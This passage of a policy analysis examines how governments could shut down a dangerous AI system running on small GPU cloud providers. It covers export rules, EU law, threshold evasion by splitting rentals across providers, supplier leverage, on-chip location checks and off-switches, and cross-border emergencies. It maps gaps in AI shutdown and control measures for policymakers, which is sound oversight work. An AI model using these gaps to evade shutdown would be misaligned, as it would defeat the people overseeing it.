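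A rule based on where a customer is headquartered is poorly suited to stopping a dangerous AI system because it places no limit on French or American customers, however harmful their workloads. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the rule as covering data centers anywhere. But the license requirement applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so a neocloud that buys chips in the United States and keeps them there is probably outside it. The threshold also allows a lot of inference. A customer just below it could run more than ninety copies of a model the size of Kimi K2.5 on H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s.

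The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority to control remote access to hardware when the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy, whereas the November rule controls the hardware itself. The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy institute, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. On November 12, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) still described the bill as having passed the House. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it becomes law first.

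### Europe and the White House accord

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. These duties apply to the developer, not to a neocloud that only rents out servers. Covenant-72B, the largest of the internet-trained models compared earlier, was trained with about one-twentieth of the 10^25 threshold.

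The EU's 2022 NIS2 directive applies to cloud and data-center companies. They have to manage security risks and give authorities a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. This could help when a neocloud loses control of its own machines, because an authority would hear about the problem sooner. But the directive doesn't generally require cloud companies to identify their customers, and it exempts most companies with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual revenue.

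AI companies signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The six companies do not include any neoclouds, nor do they include Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle.

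Some of the six could still influence neoclouds as customers or suppliers. Anthropic, for example, could require Nscale and Lambda to keep staff on call who can shut down the machines it uses. That would mostly help with Anthropic's own models, which Anthropic can already stop itself.

### Work spread over several providers

Most proposals for customer identification apply only above a threshold, because checking everyone who rents a GPU would be very expensive. Each provider counts only its own rentals to a customer toward that threshold.

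In the earlier example, a company rents 4,000 chips from fifty providers, eighty from each. If they are H100s, the total is more than five times the 760-chip threshold in the November rule, but each provider supplies only about a tenth of the threshold. All fifty could follow such a rule and never report the customer. The customer may not be hiding anything, since growing companies often rent capacity wherever they can find it. Researchers call deliberately splitting work to stay below a threshold "compute structuring", after the practice of breaking up bank deposits to avoid reports.

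The November rule partly addresses this problem by adding up a customer's use across "linked data centers". The law firm Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. That description fits several sites run by one company much better than fifty competing providers. The firm expects the threshold and the way use is added up to be important issues in the public comments, due by January 19, 2027.

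Lowering the threshold would catch more of these customers, but also many more harmless ones. Hyperdimensional points out that any fixed threshold covers more ordinary companies over time, because computing gets cheaper. Regulators could raise it to spare those companies, but by then developers will have learned to build equally capable models with less computing power.

The usual proposal for detecting a training run split among several clouds is for providers to share information, and Kryś and colleagues think detection will be difficult without it. Providers could report each large customer's use to a central body, which would add up the totals. This would work only if every provider identified the customer in the same way. Providers could also warn each other when they terminate a customer's service for dangerous activity. A warning would help even with customers far below any threshold,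 such as one running ten servers.

Both kinds of sharing are complicated for competing companies. A list of customers and their spending is commercially valuable, and EU privacy law limits what providers can do with personal data. A false warning could also shut a legitimate company out of most of the market within hours, so the company would need a quick way to appeal.

Two members of the US House introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). A report would help the hundreds of other GPU clouds only if Commerce passed the warning on, and companies with no staff looking for misuse are the least likely to file one.

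### Pressure through suppliers

SemiAnalysis counts 323 GPU clouds, but they depend on far fewer suppliers. Nvidia designed the chips that provided about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen factories could make reasonably advanced chips in 2023. A government that can't supervise hundreds of clouds might instead set conditions for the companies that supply them.

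Rules on chip makers are the most developed example of how regulation could reach small providers. A US rule in the Federal Register (2026) lets certain chips go to China if, among other conditions, the recipient uses "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access. The US government imposes this duty on foreign companies by making it a condition of sale. It could add other conditions, such as requiring an emergency contact and a tested shutdown procedure.

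This pressure works best on providers that want more chips. A neocloud planning to double in size has much more to lose from a blocked shipment than one about to close.

**Lenders** could use their contracts in a similar way, since neoclouds borrow heavily. A loan agreement could require the borrower to identify large customers and test an emergency shutdown every year. But lenders want the machines to keep earning money. If a borrower broke these terms, demanding early repayment could bankrupt it and leave the lender with thousands of used GPUs. Lenders would probably enforce the terms only if regulators required them to.

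**Data-center landlords and power companies** physically control the site. A lease could require the landlord to keep a technician on call who can disconnect a particular tenant's equipment, which would help when a neocloud can no longer trust its management software. A power company usually can't be as selective because it supplies the whole building.

Rules applied through any of these suppliers would have little effect on home gaming PCs, because their owners generally don't rent data-center space or have large equipment loans.

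### Controls built into chips

Governments could also require controls in the chips themselves, which would go wherever the chips go. Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms that people have proposed for governing AI hardware, some of which are ordinary legal or administrative tools. These are the ones most relevant to small providers:

| Mechanism | Readiness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Usable now | Each provider sees only its own customers |
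| Closing customer accounts | Usable now | Customers can move to another country's providers |
| Inspecting data centers | Usable now | Takes many inspectors; not continuous |
| Registry of advanced chips | Near-term | Needs reports on every later sale or move |
| Checking a chip's location by software | Near-term | Shows where a chip is, not what it is doing |
| Counting a chip's operations in hardware | Needs research | Requires new chips |
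| Off-switch inside the chip | Needs research | Requires new chips; owners may tamper with it |
| Several parties approving each large training run | Speculative | No prototype; one party may not respond |

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a server. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was not in Beijing. One study that Ansari cites estimates that a system with several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. As introduced in May 2025, another US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to build location checks into advanced chips and report suspected diversion. Location checks would help an authority find a small provider's hardware, but someone would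 still have to stop the job running on it.

An off-switch built into the chip could stop it without the provider's help. In one design, thousands of circuits across the chip each need a regularly renewed digital license, and the chip fails when the licenses run out. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects that 40,000 transistors per circuit is too few once designers add protection against tampering. That protection matters more with small providers, because some of their chips are in private homes where nobody can inspect them.

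Off-switches and counters are also years away. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If chip makers had started in April 2026, the system would have been ready between late 2031 and early 2034. Many small providers rent out older chips, so they would probably be among the last to have the new ones.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* covers what governments would need for a coordinated worldwide halt, a much larger task than cutting off one customer. It rates tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers and restricting what runs in them as technically ready. Moving AI chips into a small number of registered data centers would take significant work. Software monitoring, controls built into chips and restrictions on consumer hardware are the least developed.

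Moving the chips to places that authorities already watch would solve much of the small-provider problem. Neoclouds could still own the chips and find customers, as many already do from rented space. But marketplaces would lose most of their independent hosts if the rule covered all suitable hardware. The paper expresses hope that governments could exempt consumer computers unless advanced models have already spread widely or dangerous uses need very little computing power.

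### One provider, several countries

Many governments may have a claim over a single provider. Megaspeed, for example, is a Singapore cloud company with American chips that Nvidia could not fully account for. Officials suspect it of selling remote access to Chinese companies, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). Suppose some of its servers are in Malaysia and one is running a harmful AI system.

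Singapore can give orders to the company and its local staff if it has a law covering the situation. Malaysia has jurisdiction over the building and could send police to disconnect the machines. China can order a Chinese customer to stop the system, but may not want to. The United States, which designed the chips and may have discovered the problem, has no police powers in Singapore or Malaysia.

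Washington does have influence over future business. Its license requirement extends to companies' foreign subsidiaries, and BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance issued in May that a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. The November rule also requires licenses for new shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. If a country tolerates evasion, Commerce may respond with import restrictions or further license rules, according to Stan.

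These penalties take weeks or months, while an emergency may require action within hours. They could still make Megaspeed respond faster to a call from Washington, because it would want to keep buying American chips. But if the customer were French rather than Chinese, the company could refuse without breaking the remote-access rule. To act faster, governments would need to agree in advance to act on each other's requests, and each country would need a contact who can issue a binding order at night. They would also have to agree on what counts as an emergency, or Singapore might be asked to shut down a system that only the United States considers dangerous.

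### The case against wider controls

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, objects to the whole approach. According to Ansari, Mueller argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it as a general capability would require total control over networked computers, which he considers unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest skeptical position in the literature.

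Mueller's argument is convincing for small models. They run on a single gaming graphics card, so controlling every machine that could run one would mean regulating ordinary computers. The argument is weaker for the largest models, which need data-center servers that relatively few companies own. Controls on those companies could work without controls on every PC, at least until much smaller models can do the same things.

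Export controls can also drive customers away. Ansari describes a game-theoretic study which found that very strict export controls can speed up a rival country's own chip development. A provider using Chinese chips has less to fear from American export penalties, so heavy use of those penalties now could weaken their effect later.

A central record of who rents computing power, and how much, would also reduce privacy. Even if providers never read anyone's code, the record would reveal companies' research plans and could expose political groups or journalists to a hostile government. Sastry and colleagues, who support governing computing power, warn that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse tools such as chip registries.

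Compliance is also harder for small companies. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that cloud companies built their procedures on nearly twenty years of treating rented computing as outside export law. Vast.ai had more than 19,000 sign-ups in February 2026 and revenue of about $1 million a month. If a basic identity check cost $2, checking every sign-up would take about 4 percent of that revenue, and if tracing a customer's owners cost $20, doing so for every sign-up would take 38 percent. Either check would take a negligible share of revenue at CoreWeave, which earns far more and has fewer, larger customers.

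Strict rules could therefore strengthen the hyperscalers, which already have large compliance departments. The November rule may have a similar effect in the five countries it singles out, because it exempts buyers with US headquarters from the new license if the exporter reports the shipments, but doesn't exempt local neoclouds. Having fewer providers would make it easier to cut off an AI system's computing power, but it would also give a handful of companies more say over who can use AI.

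Regulators could reduce this effect by matching each duty to the size of the rental. Every provider could keep an emergency contact and a tested way to shut down a customer's machines, while only large rentals would require a full ownership check. A government could also run a shared identity service that checks each customer once, so that every cloud the customer uses doesn't have to repeat the check. For marketplace hosts who are individuals with a single PC, the marketplace would have to take on the duty.
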